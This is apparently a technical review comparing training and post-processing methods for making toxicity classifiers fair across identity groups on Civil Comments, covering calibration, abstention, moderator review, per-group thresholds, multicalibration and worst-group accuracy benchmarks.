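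Disagreement among raters causes another difficulty, even if the majority label is acceptable. A site may want people to judge satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, where the right answer depends on context. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), which includes tests on Civil Comments, reports that a model can be more confident about posts on which people disagree more. If moderators see only the posts with low model confidence, they would then miss the contested ones. The paper recommends checking any signal used to select posts for human review against actual disagreement between raters. It also notes that a comment contested among these raters may not be contested in another community.

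### Abstention after other ways of reducing bias

Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, tested whether making a text classifier fairer harms abstention more generally. They compared several debiasing methods on telling happy tweets from sad ones and on predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They considered a classifier fair if, within each class, it was right about equally often for each ethnic or gender group. They measured abstention by the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better.

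When the test data had the same imbalances as the training data, fairer models were generally worse at abstaining, and accuracy alone understated the harm. On the biographies, two debiasing methods reduced accuracy by only 0.9% and 1.5% in relative terms, but increased the area under the curve by more than 25% and 34%. When Kuzmin and colleagues balanced the test data so that each class had equal numbers from both groups, the harm on the biographies mostly disappeared, and debiasing improved both accuracy and abstention on the tweets.

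Reweighting every combination of group and label, as Surana does, gave the best compromise on the imbalanced data. It left the area under the curve unchanged on the biographies and increased it least on the tweets. This agrees with Surana's finding that abstention still works after reweighting, although Surana's curve got worse. Kuzmin and colleagues used only two demographic groups in each task, so their rarest combinations may have been less rare than Surana's. They did not test group DRO.

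Kuzmin and colleagues' results also show why a site should measure fairness at the coverage it will use. They replaced the least certain predictions with the correct answers, as a perfect reviewer would. On the biographies, one method that penalises differences in loss between groups was about as fair as the others without review. Once reviewers handled 15% of the cases, it was less fair than a model with no debiasing. Joint reweighting was slightly less fair than some methods without review, but became fairer than them when reviewers handled about 20%.

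The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) shows that abstention is not a substitute for a fair classifier. The models that could abstain had lower overall error, but their predictions were no more balanced between demographic groups. In one comparison, models that did not abstain scored best on five of six fairness measures.

### Making abstention fairer

Lee and colleagues prove that if a classifier's scores are calibrated within every group, raising the confidence cut-off for abstention increases both accuracy and precision in each group. Such a classifier is right 70% of the time on comments with a confidence of 0.7, whatever identity they mention, so the site always gives up its least accurate decisions first.

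Calibration also limits each group's error rate on the comments the classifier decides, to at most 5% with a shared cut-off of 0.95. Surana measured an error rate of 12% for comments about white people at 70% coverage, so if the cut-off was shared, ERM's scores for this group were too confident. Calibration does not guarantee equal coverage, though. If most comments about a group are hard to judge, more of them will go to moderators.

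To move a network towards this condition, Lee and colleagues add a penalty during training. They train a small classifier for each group on the network's internal features, then compare how well the classifier for a comment's own group and the classifier for a randomly chosen group predict its label. If the own-group classifier is much better, the features relate to the label differently across groups, and the penalty pushes the network to change them. On Civil Comments, the penalty reduced the average precision gap to 0.010, compared with 0.013 for group DRO, with almost the same accuracy. On chest X-rays, the penalty reduced the gap from 0.064 to 0.031, while group DRO increased it to 0.080. The penalty reduced the gap most on census data, from 0.220 to 0.021, but average accuracy fell from 0.931 to 0.887.

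*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves a similar result for models that predict a number, such as the fraction of raters who would call a comment toxic. If knowing the group would add no information about the answer beyond what the model's features contain, the average squared error falls in every group as coverage falls.

A developer can also control how often the classifier abstains in each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing classifier's decisions to meet chosen limits on unfairness and abstention. The adjustment needs only unlabelled examples, and its guarantees on those limits hold however good the original classifier is. Accuracy still depends on that classifier, so the method could not correct the error when ERM confidently scores a toxic comment as harmless.

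Other methods change the reason for abstaining. The method in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) rejects predictions that seem unfair as well as uncertain ones, and explains each rejection. This could catch a confident false alarm that a confidence cut-off would miss. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) addresses very small groups, where a lack of data can make a model abstain too often. Its method uses evidence from the broader group that contains them, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent decision.

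A site without enough moderators could also correct suspicious predictions automatically. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) remove information about the author's group from the network's features, measure how much each prediction changes, and replace only the predictions that change most. On the tweets with their original imbalance, their fairness measure rose from 61.8 to 77.2, while accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.8%. When they replaced the least confident predictions instead, fairness rose only to 68.4 and accuracy fell to 77.6%. A system that selects predictions only for low confidence will therefore miss much of the bias.

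### Limited reviewer time

Risk–coverage curves leave out the cost of human review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, include it by fixing the share α of comments that moderators can read. If moderators are always right, the accuracy of the whole system is

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + α · review efficiency

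Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have misclassified. We can calculate it for Surana's ERM model from the risk–coverage figures.

| Comments sent for review | Classifier errors among them | Error of the whole system afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 32% | 2.2% |
| Next 10% | 12% | 1.0% |
| Next 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour, the upper end of its range for short text. At that speed, a site with 100,000 comments a day would need 100 hours of work for each row of the table. The first 100 hours would correct about 3,200 errors, and the third 100 hours only about 500. News comments are often longer than tweets, so reviewing them would probably take longer.

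The overall error hardly reflects the smaller groups, so a site would also need to calculate review efficiency for each identity to see whether moderators spend their time where the classifier is most often wrong.

Kivlichan and colleagues tested whether moderators should review the comments with the highest toxicity scores or those the classifier was least certain about. They trained several versions of BERT on Wikipedia comments and tested them on a million comments from Civil Comments, where AUC without review was only about 0.8. Reviewing the uncertain comments gave the whole system a higher AUC. But when moderators could read a large share of the comments, the highest-scoring ones contained more classifier errors. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because false alarms outnumber missed abuse.

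Reviewing some of the highest-scoring comments seems especially useful for a model with many confident false alarms, such as Surana's reweighted one. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of high-scoring and uncertain comments on sites where a moderator must approve every removal. They also tried focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples during training. It was another change to the training objective that improved ranking, as measured by AUC, but harmed abstention, because it made uncertainty a worse guide to errors.

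Real moderators make mistakes and disagree, so these calculations overstate the benefit of review. They also assume that review is immediate. If a site leaves posts visible until someone reads them, harmful ones can do damage while they wait. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models this harm as proportional to the views a post collects, which a platform can't know in advance. If the site hides posts until review, harmless comments may appear only after the discussion has moved on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so comments about those groups could be delayed more often even when every moderator eventually makes the right decision.

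## What can be repaired after training

A repair after training changes only a finished model's scores or threshold, not the network itself. It requires a held-out sample of labelled comments but no new training run. Human review is expensive, so a site has good reason to improve the scores before deciding which comments to send to people.

Applying the same increasing function to every score leaves all the AUCs unchanged. Applying a separate increasing function to each identity's scores can change the order of scores between groups but not within a group. Subgroup AUC depends only on the order within a group, so neither kind of repair can raise it for Surana's models.

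### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, so the new score is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). At T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Values of T below 1 push scores towards 0 or 1. No score crosses 0.5, so decisions at that threshold do not change. Temperature scaling also keeps comments in the same order of confidence, so it cannot repair abstention under group DRO.

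Surana tried temperatures from 0.5 to 5.0 and kept the one with the lowest log loss on the validation comments. For all three models the best value was 1.0, which leaves the predictions unchanged. This is unsurprising for ERM, which had an overall ECE of 0.013, but odd for group DRO, which had an ECE of 0.134.

A badly calibrated model can have its lowest log loss at temperature T = 1, but only if the average of z · (p − y) is zero, where p is the score and y the label. For example, if a model's scores are all too high, those below 0.5 would improve with a lower temperature and those above 0.5 with a higher one, so the two effects can cancel.

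Underconfident and overconfident scores do not usually cancel out when a temperature is fitted. In the earlier example of a shifted classifier, 900 mild comments score 0.18 although 5% are toxic, and 100 heated ones score 0.86 although 60% are toxic. The best temperature is about 0.68, which moves the mild comments to 0.09 and the heated ones to 0.93, and halves the ECE from 0.14 to 0.07. For the best temperature to return to 1.0, the model would also have to make some very confident mistakes. Group DRO did make such mistakes, so cancellation is possible.

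It would still be a coincidence if the errors cancelled in both the reweighted and the group DRO model, because their scores are distributed so differently. The temperature search may have tried only widely spaced values, or it may contain a mistake. Surana instead argues that group DRO broke the link between confidence and correctness, and that no single temperature can restore it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the best temperature would be exactly 1.0.

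Surana also calls temperature scaling a correction for uniform shifts, but temperature scaling rescales logits and cannot shift them. Platt scaling can do both, because it replaces each logit z with a·z + b and fits a and b to held-out labels. With a = 1 and b = −1.4, it would repair the example above completely. It keeps comments in the same order by score but can change their order by confidence, so it might also make abstention work again under group DRO. Between 68% and 76% of the harmless identity comments that Surana examined scored higher under group DRO than under ERM, so a shift is worth testing for.

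Futami and Ishida compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling and a multicalibration method on Civil Comments and on photographs of celebrities. Platt scaling worked well, especially for reducing expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling was less reliable in some of the photograph experiments, and they suggest that a single temperature may not be enough to correct errors in subgroups. For each measure of calibration, the most effective method did not greatly reduce accuracy.

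### Subtracting the shift from reweighting

In the ideal case, reweighting adds a known constant to each group's logits, and prior correction subtracts it again:

logit(corrected score) = logit(score) − log(n₀/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are again the numbers of harmless and toxic training comments about that identity. The constant is 2.44 for the background and 0.92 for comments about gay people. For comments with a true probability of 0.30, the correction brings the ideal reweighted scores, 0.83 for the background and 0.52 for comments about gay people, back to 0.30.

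The correction also undoes the improvement in ranking. In the eight-comment example, it moves the harmless comment about the fence back above the insult, and BPSN AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.75. A fully corrected model has the same scores as an ideal ERM model, so the developer might as well have trained with ERM.

A partial correction is more useful. The developer can calibrate the background by subtracting 2.44 from every background logit, and choose how much to subtract from the logits of comments about gay people. The table uses the normal model from the section on the conflict between ranking and calibration.

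| Subtracted from comments about gay people | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | ECE for these comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.44 (keeps the ranking) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 1.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.92 (full correction) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0 |

A site could therefore train one model and choose the compromise afterwards, without retraining for each option. An ERM model would be an equally good starting point if both networks behaved ideally.

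Surana did not test prior correction, and the formula would probably have made the scores worse. The reweighted model's background ECE was only 0.025, so its background scores had hardly shifted. Subtracting 2.44 from the log-odds would turn a roughly correct score of 0.30 into 0.04. For comments about white people, most of the error came from scores that were already too low, and the formula would lower them further. A developer should estimate the shift from held-out comments instead of deriving it from the weights. For group DRO, the formula also requires the final group weights, which depend on the training run.

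### Separate thresholds for each identity

A site can keep the model's scores and set a separate threshold τ_g for each identity g, flagging a comment about g when its score exceeds τ_g. Using only the ERM model, Surana chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought each group's total error rate closest to the background's on the validation set. The table shows how far each group's error rate exceeds the background's on the test set. A dash marks groups without a reported result.

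| Comments that mention | ERM, 0.5 | Reweighted, 0.5 | Group DRO, 0.5 | ERM, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | +0.199 | +0.217 | +0.205 | +0.197 |
| Black people | +0.167 | +0.228 | +0.147 | – |
| Muslims | +0.093 | +0.069 | +0.070 | +0.112 |
| Gay or lesbian people | +0.165 | +0.126 | +0.137 | – |
| Christians | +0.038 | +0.017 | +0.012 | +0.030 |
| Women | +0.036 | +0.041 | +0.038 | +0.047 |
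| Men | +0.051 | +0.059 | +0.059 | +0.047 |

Neither fairness method reduces the gap for every group at a threshold of 0.5. Reweighting narrows it for three groups and widens it for four, while group DRO narrows it for four and widens it for three. Tuning the threshold has little effect, narrowing the gap for white people by 0.002 and widening it for Muslims by 0.019. If the background's error rate stayed the same, no group's result changed by more than about six comments. The validation set is as small as the test set, with perhaps 250 comments about Muslims, so the search was unlikely to find the best threshold for them.

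Surana attributes the failure to a small tail of harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic comments in the same range. This explanation fits the reweighted and group DRO models better than the ERM model, which rarely gave harmless comments extreme scores.

The target itself is a more likely cause. If scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest total error in every group, because a comment that scores below 0.5 is more likely to be harmless than toxic. A group's lowest possible error depends on its toxicity rate and on how well the classifier separates its comments. If the evidence is normally distributed, ERM's AUCs and the toxicity rates estimated earlier give a lowest total error of about 27% for white people, 14% for Muslims and 5% for the background. The gaps from the background would be about 0.22 and 0.08, close to the 0.199 and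 0.093 that Surana measured. A site could close them with thresholds only by making more mistakes on background comments.

Thresholds are much better at equalising one kind of error. Raising a group's threshold either lowers the share of its harmless comments that the site removes or leaves it unchanged, so the site can match this share to the background's. In the normal model, this means raising the threshold for comments about gay people from 0.5 to 0.82.

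| | Background, 0.5 | Mentions gay people, 0.5 | Mentions gay people, 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments removed | 1.3% | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| Toxic comments left up | 59% | 30% | 59% |
| Total error | 5.9% | 13.5% | 17.6% |

Each kind of error is now equally common in the two groups, but the gap in total error has grown from 7.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A group's total error is the average of its two error rates, weighted by its shares of harmless and toxic comments. The site misses most toxic comments, so the group with more toxic comments has a higher total error.

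Gupta and colleagues state this conflict as a theorem: if base rates differ between groups, a model can have equal error rates of both kinds and equal accuracy only when it predicts at random. There is another exception, when a classifier is equally accurate on toxic and harmless comments. If it is right on 80% of each in every group, its accuracy is 80% in every group, whatever the base rates. Toxicity classifiers at a threshold of 0.5 are usually far from this balance, so the exception has little practical value here.

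*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes a repair that can give every group the same share of flagged comments, the same share of toxic comments caught, or the same rates of both kinds of error. The repaired classifier adds a group-dependent offset to the expected loss of each decision and picks the decision with the lowest total. With two classes and known group membership, this works like a separate threshold for each group. Sometimes it must also add a little random noise to the scores to break ties. If the original scores are the true probabilities, no other classifier that meets the same target makes fewer errors. The framework doesn't target calibration within groups, because it adjusts decisions and does not produce new probabilities.

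Surana did not report tuned thresholds for the other two models. Tuning group DRO's threshold would have been the more informative of the two, since its scores seem too high nearly everywhere and 0.5 is probably the wrong threshold even for the background.

### Recalibrating several groups at once

The simplest way to recalibrate groups is to fit Platt scaling to each one separately. This estimates the shift from labels, so it works even if the network's output doesn't follow the ideal formula. It fails when a comment belongs to two groups, because each group may have a different correction.

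Multicalibration was designed for overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it together with an algorithm that repeatedly patches the scores:

1. Divide the scores into narrow bands, and take the comments in one band that mention one identity.
2. Compare their average score with the share of them labelled toxic.
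3. If the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, add or subtract it from all their scores.
4. Repeat for every band and identity until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

In an invented example, 60 comments all score 0.60. Of the 20 that mention only gay people, 20% are labelled toxic. The share is 80% for the 20 that mention only Muslims and 40% for the 20 that mention both.

| Step | Only gay people | Both | Only Muslims |
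|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gay people, band 0.60: 30% are toxic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Muslims, band 0.60: 80% are toxic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Muslims, band 0.30: 40% are toxic | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Gay people, band 0.30: 20% are toxic | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The scores for comments about Muslims were calibrated at the start, since 60% of those comments were toxic. The first patch corrected the scores for comments about gay people but made the scores for comments about Muslims less accurate, so the algorithm has to keep checking. It must eventually stop because each patch lowers the squared error by at least a minimum amount, and the squared error can't fall below zero.

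For the same reason, patching need not make the scores less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can be built so that its squared error exceeds that of any chosen starting model by at most six times the tolerance, and that large changes to the scores are improvements. This guarantee does not cover ranking between groups. Multicalibrated scores follow each group's labelled toxicity rate, so applying the method to a reweighted model would tend to reverse its gains in BPSN AUC, as prior correction does.

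Patching needs many labelled comments. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, halving the tolerance multiplies the required sample by about 45, and making the smallest group ten times rarer multiplies it by about 32. Adding more groups of the same size increases the sample only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of their number. These are worst-case figures, and patching may need far fewer comments on real data.

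Jin and colleagues compared several corrections on Civil Comments, fitting each to about 45,000 comments and using about 45,000 others to choose its settings. If identities are spread evenly, roughly 1,100 comments in each half mention gay people, compared with about 130 in Surana's validation set. The table gives the smoothed calibration error in the worst of eight identity groups, averaged over ten splits of the comments.

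| Correction | Worst-group error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.119 |
| A constant for each identity | 0.071 |
| Patching one band and identity at a time | 0.065 to 0.091 |
| Boosting within each score band | 0.037 to 0.046 |
| Small decision trees, no bands | 0.025 |

The ranges show how the results vary with between 10 and 100 bands. Patching did not clearly improve on adding a constant for each identity, although the constants are meant only to correct each group's average score. The method Jin and colleagues propose did best. It adds up many decision trees with at most two splits each, so one tree might raise the scores of comments that mention Muslims and already score above 0.6. The trees are fitted to minimise squared error, which fell from 0.0589 to 0.0516, and a second round brought no further gain. A better-calibrated starting model would probably gain less. Jin and colleagues do not report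 how the corrections changed the AUCs between groups.

### Multicalibration in large-scale use

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Meta's engineers often struggled to say which groups a model should protect, so the method needs only a list of features. It fits decision trees to these features and the current score, then uses the corrected score as an input to the next round. It stops when another round would increase the log loss on held-out data. If the first round would increase it, the original model stays unchanged.

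In live tests on 27 models, the method significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved log loss for 88.7% and ECE for 86.0%, and the median model's ECE fell by 54%. Accuracy did not fall in most cases, and the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, rose for 76.7% of the models. Some models got worse. Tax and colleagues examined some of these and traced most of the declines to errors in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

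These results may not carry over to toxicity classification. Tax and colleagues have not tested the method on text, though they suggest it could use embeddings, a language model's numerical representations of text. They also warn that the method may do harm when the data change after calibration, as happens on news sites when a new topic dominates the comments.

The method's safeguards against overfitting would also limit corrections for small identity groups. By default, each correction must cover at least 160 examples, and the sum of p(1 − p) over those examples must be at least 20. The second rule requires roughly 270 comments if they score about 0.08, and about 2,000 if they score 0.01. With a calibration set the size of Surana's, the method could hardly make any correction specific to comments about Jewish people. These safeguards are sensible, but they mean that the groups with the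 least reliable scores may not benefit.

### Knowing which identity a comment mentions

Every repair that treats groups differently requires the site to know which identity groups a new comment mentions. Raters labelled these in Civil Comments, but live comments have no such labels, so a second classifier has to predict them.

The second classifier can be unfair too. Gupta and colleagues trained models to detect which of seven ethnic groups a social media post is directed at or about. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on posts that target a group with the accuracy on posts that don't. Under ordinary training, it ranged from 65% for Native Americans to 87% for Black people. A loss that penalises differences between groups narrowed the range to 78–84% and raised the average, though accuracy for Black people fell by three points. Detecting a mention should be easier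 than detecting a target, but a keyword list would still miss many cases.

Even a good detector makes many false detections when comments rarely mention a group. Suppose 600 of 100,000 comments mention gay people, and the detector finds 80% of them while wrongly marking 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. It marks 480 comments correctly and 4,970 wrongly, so about nine in ten of the comments it marks don't mention gay people.

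If the site then applies the full prior correction to ideal reweighted scores, the two kinds of mistake distort the scores of 5,090 comments, more than eight times the 600 the repair was intended for. The 120 missed comments receive the background's correction, which moves a comment with a true probability of 0.50 to 0.18. The 4,970 wrongly marked comments receive too small a correction, so one with a true probability of 0.30 ends up at 0.66 and crosses the threshold.

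A site can limit this damage by using the detector's probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Xian and Zhao multiply each group's offset by the predicted probability of membership, so a comment with a 9% chance of belonging to a group receives 9% of that group's offset. They show that the remaining unfairness depends on how well calibrated the detector is, so an uncertain detector is acceptable if its probabilities are right. If the site wants to equalise error rates, the detector must estimate the probability of each combination of identity and toxicity label, because the true label is unknown when the comment arrives. Coded insults are likely to be the hardest case, because a model that doesn't recognise the group behind a code word will often also miss the insult.

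## Whether any training method wins on every measure

Each of Surana's models keeps some of its weaknesses even after repairs made once training is finished, so the choice of training method still matters. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A site choosing between the two could then pick the dominant method whatever its priorities.

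The table summarises Surana's results. Its AUCs and identity-group calibration figures are averages over all identity groups with a published result.

| Measure | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ECE, background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE, identity groups | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.124 |
| Size of the calibration gap | 0.067 | 0.134 | 0.012 |
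| Harmless identity comments scoring above 0.99 | 0% | 2.5–4.3% | 1.5–3.3% |
| Error rate as coverage falls | Falls steeply | Falls less steeply | Rises |

ERM is best in five of the seven rows, but no method dominates another, which is also Surana's conclusion. ERM does at least as well as reweighting on every measure except BPSN AUC. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a low BPSN AUC for groups with high toxicity rates, so a site that accepts the labelled rates could reasonably disregard that row, and ERM would then dominate reweighting. Group DRO would still have the smallest calibration gap, though mainly because it makes the background scores worse.

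The result also depends on how many measures the table includes, because each extra row gives a weaker method another chance to come first.

### Surana's preference for reweighting

No method is best on every measure, but Surana calls reweighting "the more defensible practical choice", citing better calibration, compatibility with abstention and equivalent ranking. This recommendation is consistent with the table, but it requires deciding which measures matter most.

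The three reasons support reweighting over group DRO but not over ERM, which is better calibrated than reweighting and better suited to abstention. Reweighting has an overall ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.134 for group DRO, and their overall AUCs are almost equal. But the overall ECE mostly reflects background comments. Reweighting has a higher ECE than group DRO in five of the eight identity groups, and its ECE for comments about white people is almost twice as high (0.257 against 0.135). The recommendation's reliance on overall calibration is odd, because Surana's main argument is that overall calibration can hide unfairness to these groups.

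ERM is the better choice if the rankings are treated as equal and the decision depends on calibration and abstention. Reweighting is preferable only for a site that requires a higher BPSN AUC than ERM provides and also wants to use abstention. Such a site would have to accept more missed abuse and avoid automatically removing comments with very high scores.

### Worst-group accuracy in larger comparisons

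Larger studies usually judge methods by worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of identity and toxicity label where it does worst. Many use the version of Civil Comments from WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmark datasets. This version has eight identities and two labels, which make 16 groups.

By this measure, both fairness methods have usually done better than ERM. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results of 72.0% for reweighting by group, the kind of simple balancing that Idrissi and colleagues tested, and 70.0% for group DRO. Both figures have a standard deviation of about two points, so the difference may be chance. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 58.6% for ERM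 and 69.0% for group DRO, with average accuracies of 92.1% and 89.9% respectively.

In the broadest comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and retrained the best one from three random starts. The table shows some of their results on Civil Comments when identity labels were available. Precision here is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. Yang and colleagues call it worst precision because it is lower than the precision for comments classified as harmless.

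| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Precision | Overall AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 85.4% | 57.8% | 0.900 | 0.081 |
| Reweighted | 72.5% | 82.5% | 50.8% | 0.895 | 0.120 |
| Square-root reweighted | 71.7% | 83.3% | 52.5% | 0.897 | 0.103 |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 81.8% | 49.6% | 0.888 | 0.122 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 63.2% | 85.5% | 57.8% | 0.899 | 0.074 |
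| Last-layer retraining | 69.6% | 83.3% | 52.3% | 0.895 | 0.166 |

Average accuracy is lower than in the figures from Jo and colleagues, partly because about 18% of the comments in this version of the data are toxic, compared with 11% in WILDS.

Reweighting beats group DRO on all ten measures that Yang and colleagues report, although some differences are smaller than the variation between runs. But none of the 18 alternatives to ERM in their full table matches it on all three of worst-group accuracy, precision and ECE. All ten methods with a worst-group accuracy above 69% have an ECE of at least 0.103 and a precision of at most 53.5%.

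The published rates imply the following numbers of errors in 1,000 comments, of which about 180 are toxic.

| Method | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91 | 55 |
| Reweighted | 134 | 40 |
| Group DRO | 140 | 42 |

Reweighting catches about 15 more toxic comments than ERM and wrongly flags about 43 more harmless ones. Its overall AUC is no higher, so it is no better at separating the two. Much of its gain in worst-group accuracy probably comes from labelling more comments toxic overall, and lowering ERM's threshold might achieve part of that gain.

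Yang and colleagues found the same conflict on several datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst precision, in a roughly linear relationship. They warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure, because it reflects how well a classifier finds the examples in each group but doesn't fully account for false alarms.

Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect test of bias from identity words. Yang and colleagues calculated how much the identity mentioned in a comment reveals about its label, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The result was 0.02 for Civil Comments, compared with 0.67 for the bird photographs, where the background usually indicates the type of bird. Although toxicity rates are high for comments about a few identities, the low worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments may be largely due to the rarity of toxic comments.

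### When identity labels are missing

The methods ranked differently when Yang and colleagues withheld the identity labels. Methods that need groups could then define them only by the two toxicity labels.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy with identity labels | Worst-group accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| Reweighted | 72.5% | 59.3% |
| Square-root reweighted | 71.7% | 68.6% |
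| Group DRO | 70.6% | 61.5% |

The size of the shift in the scores probably explains this. Balancing the two labels ideally raises every logit by about 1.5 at this dataset's toxicity rate. ERM misses many toxic comments, so raising the scores moderately helps its worst group. Raising them further pushes many harmless comments over the threshold, especially those about identities that already score high, and one of these harmless groups can become the new worst group.

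Square-root reweighting bases the weights on the square root of each class's size, which halves the ideal shift to about 0.75. This seems to be a better compromise for Civil Comments. On the celebrity photographs, however, it reached 66.9% while full reweighting reached 69.6%, so the best strength of reweighting depends on the data.

### Choosing the final model

A developer usually trains with several settings and can stop each run at several points, so there are many models to choose from. The measure the developer uses to choose one can affect the result as much as the training objective can.

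Yang and colleagues tested this by selecting models without identity labels and comparing each one with the best available model. The table shows how far, on average, the selected models' worst-group accuracy fell below the best model's on Civil Comments.

| Rule for choosing the model | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worse of the two labels | 3.2 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 3.5 |
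| Highest overall AUC | 8.2 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 13.7 |
| Lowest overall ECE | 14.4 |

For comparison, reweighting with identity labels improved on ERM by 8.8 points. A developer who trained with a fairness method and then kept the model with the highest overall accuracy could lose all of that gain. Most comments are harmless, so a model that rarely flags anything can still have high overall accuracy. Selecting for low ECE also lowers worst-group accuracy, because a calibrated classifier gives many toxic comments scores below the 0.5 threshold. The losses vary between methods, with standard deviations of 5 to 14 points.

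Yang and colleagues recommend the first rule, which needs no identity labels. However, for their results with identity labels, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. These results show the best each method can achieve, so a developer should expect somewhat less.

Even when the network is BERT, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments ranges from 48.0% to 69.4% in these studies. The higher figure comes from To and colleagues, who trained for longer. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the lower one in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, from a test where only one identity was known when they chose the model. This 21-point range is wider than most differences between methods, so comparing a new method with an ERM result from another paper can be misleading.

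Worst-group accuracy is unreliable for choosing a model if the validation groups are tiny. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found erratic results for several methods on images and attributed them to validation sets with only two examples per minority group. Surana's validation set would have more examples per group, but probably only a few dozen toxic comments about gay people and fewer about Jewish people. Surana trained every model for two epochs and describes no comparable search for the best settings. The dominance table therefore compares three particular models, any of which might improve with tuning.

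### Methods that might avoid the trade-off

Last-layer retraining takes a network trained with ERM and refits only its final layer on a small balanced set of comments. This takes little compute, and when attribute labels were missing it had the highest worst-group accuracy averaged across all 12 datasets (66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ERM). But on Civil Comments its ECE was twice that of ERM. Balanced data shift the logits in the same way as subsampling, so recalibration might correct part of this error. Its reported worst-group accuracy also varies, from 70.1% in To and colleagues to 58.0% in Jo and colleagues, who list a version that uses group labels from the training data.

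Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that let a single final classifier work best in every group. This could help calibration, because a score based on such features should mean the same thing whichever identity a comment mentions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, its ECE of 0.074 was slightly lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was no better. They did not measure calibration within identity groups, where the method should help most. When only one identity was known, however, Gourabathina and colleagues found worst-group accuracies of 63.6% to 67.0%, compared with 48.0% for ERM.

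Several newer methods need few or no identity labels. To and colleagues freeze an ERM network and replace its final layer with 15 small classifiers, each of which labels a comment by its distance from a typical toxic and a typical harmless example. The classifiers train on different random subsets, and a penalty keeps their typical examples from becoming too similar. The aim is for some of them to work on comments that a single classifier gets wrong. Without identity labels, this raised worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments from 63.2% to 69.9%. With a network trained for longer, however, the method scored 68.9% and plain ERM 69.4%, so longer training alone achieved about as much as the new method.

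Gourabathina and colleagues propose MARLA, which Jo and colleagues list as LEIA. It gives more weight to held-out comments on which an ERM model assigns a low probability to the correct label. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which these comments vary most, and learns a correction to the logits that uses only those directions. This restriction is meant to correct shared mistakes without disturbing the rest of the classifier. MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 71.6% without identity labels and 72.9% when the researchers used those labels to choose the model.

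MARLA probably lowers average accuracy slightly, as most of the other methods do. Its average accuracy is 91.4%, while ERM's is 92.3% in another table by Gourabathina and colleagues. MARLA appears to raise average accuracy in this comparison because ERM is listed at 85.4%. But the ERM figures here are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, whose version of the data has more toxic comments.

Jo and colleagues instead weight each training comment individually. They build a reference set from validation comments, mostly from under-represented groups, and give more weight to training comments that resemble reference comments with the same label. On Civil Comments, their method reached 71.0% in the worst group and 89.9% on average.

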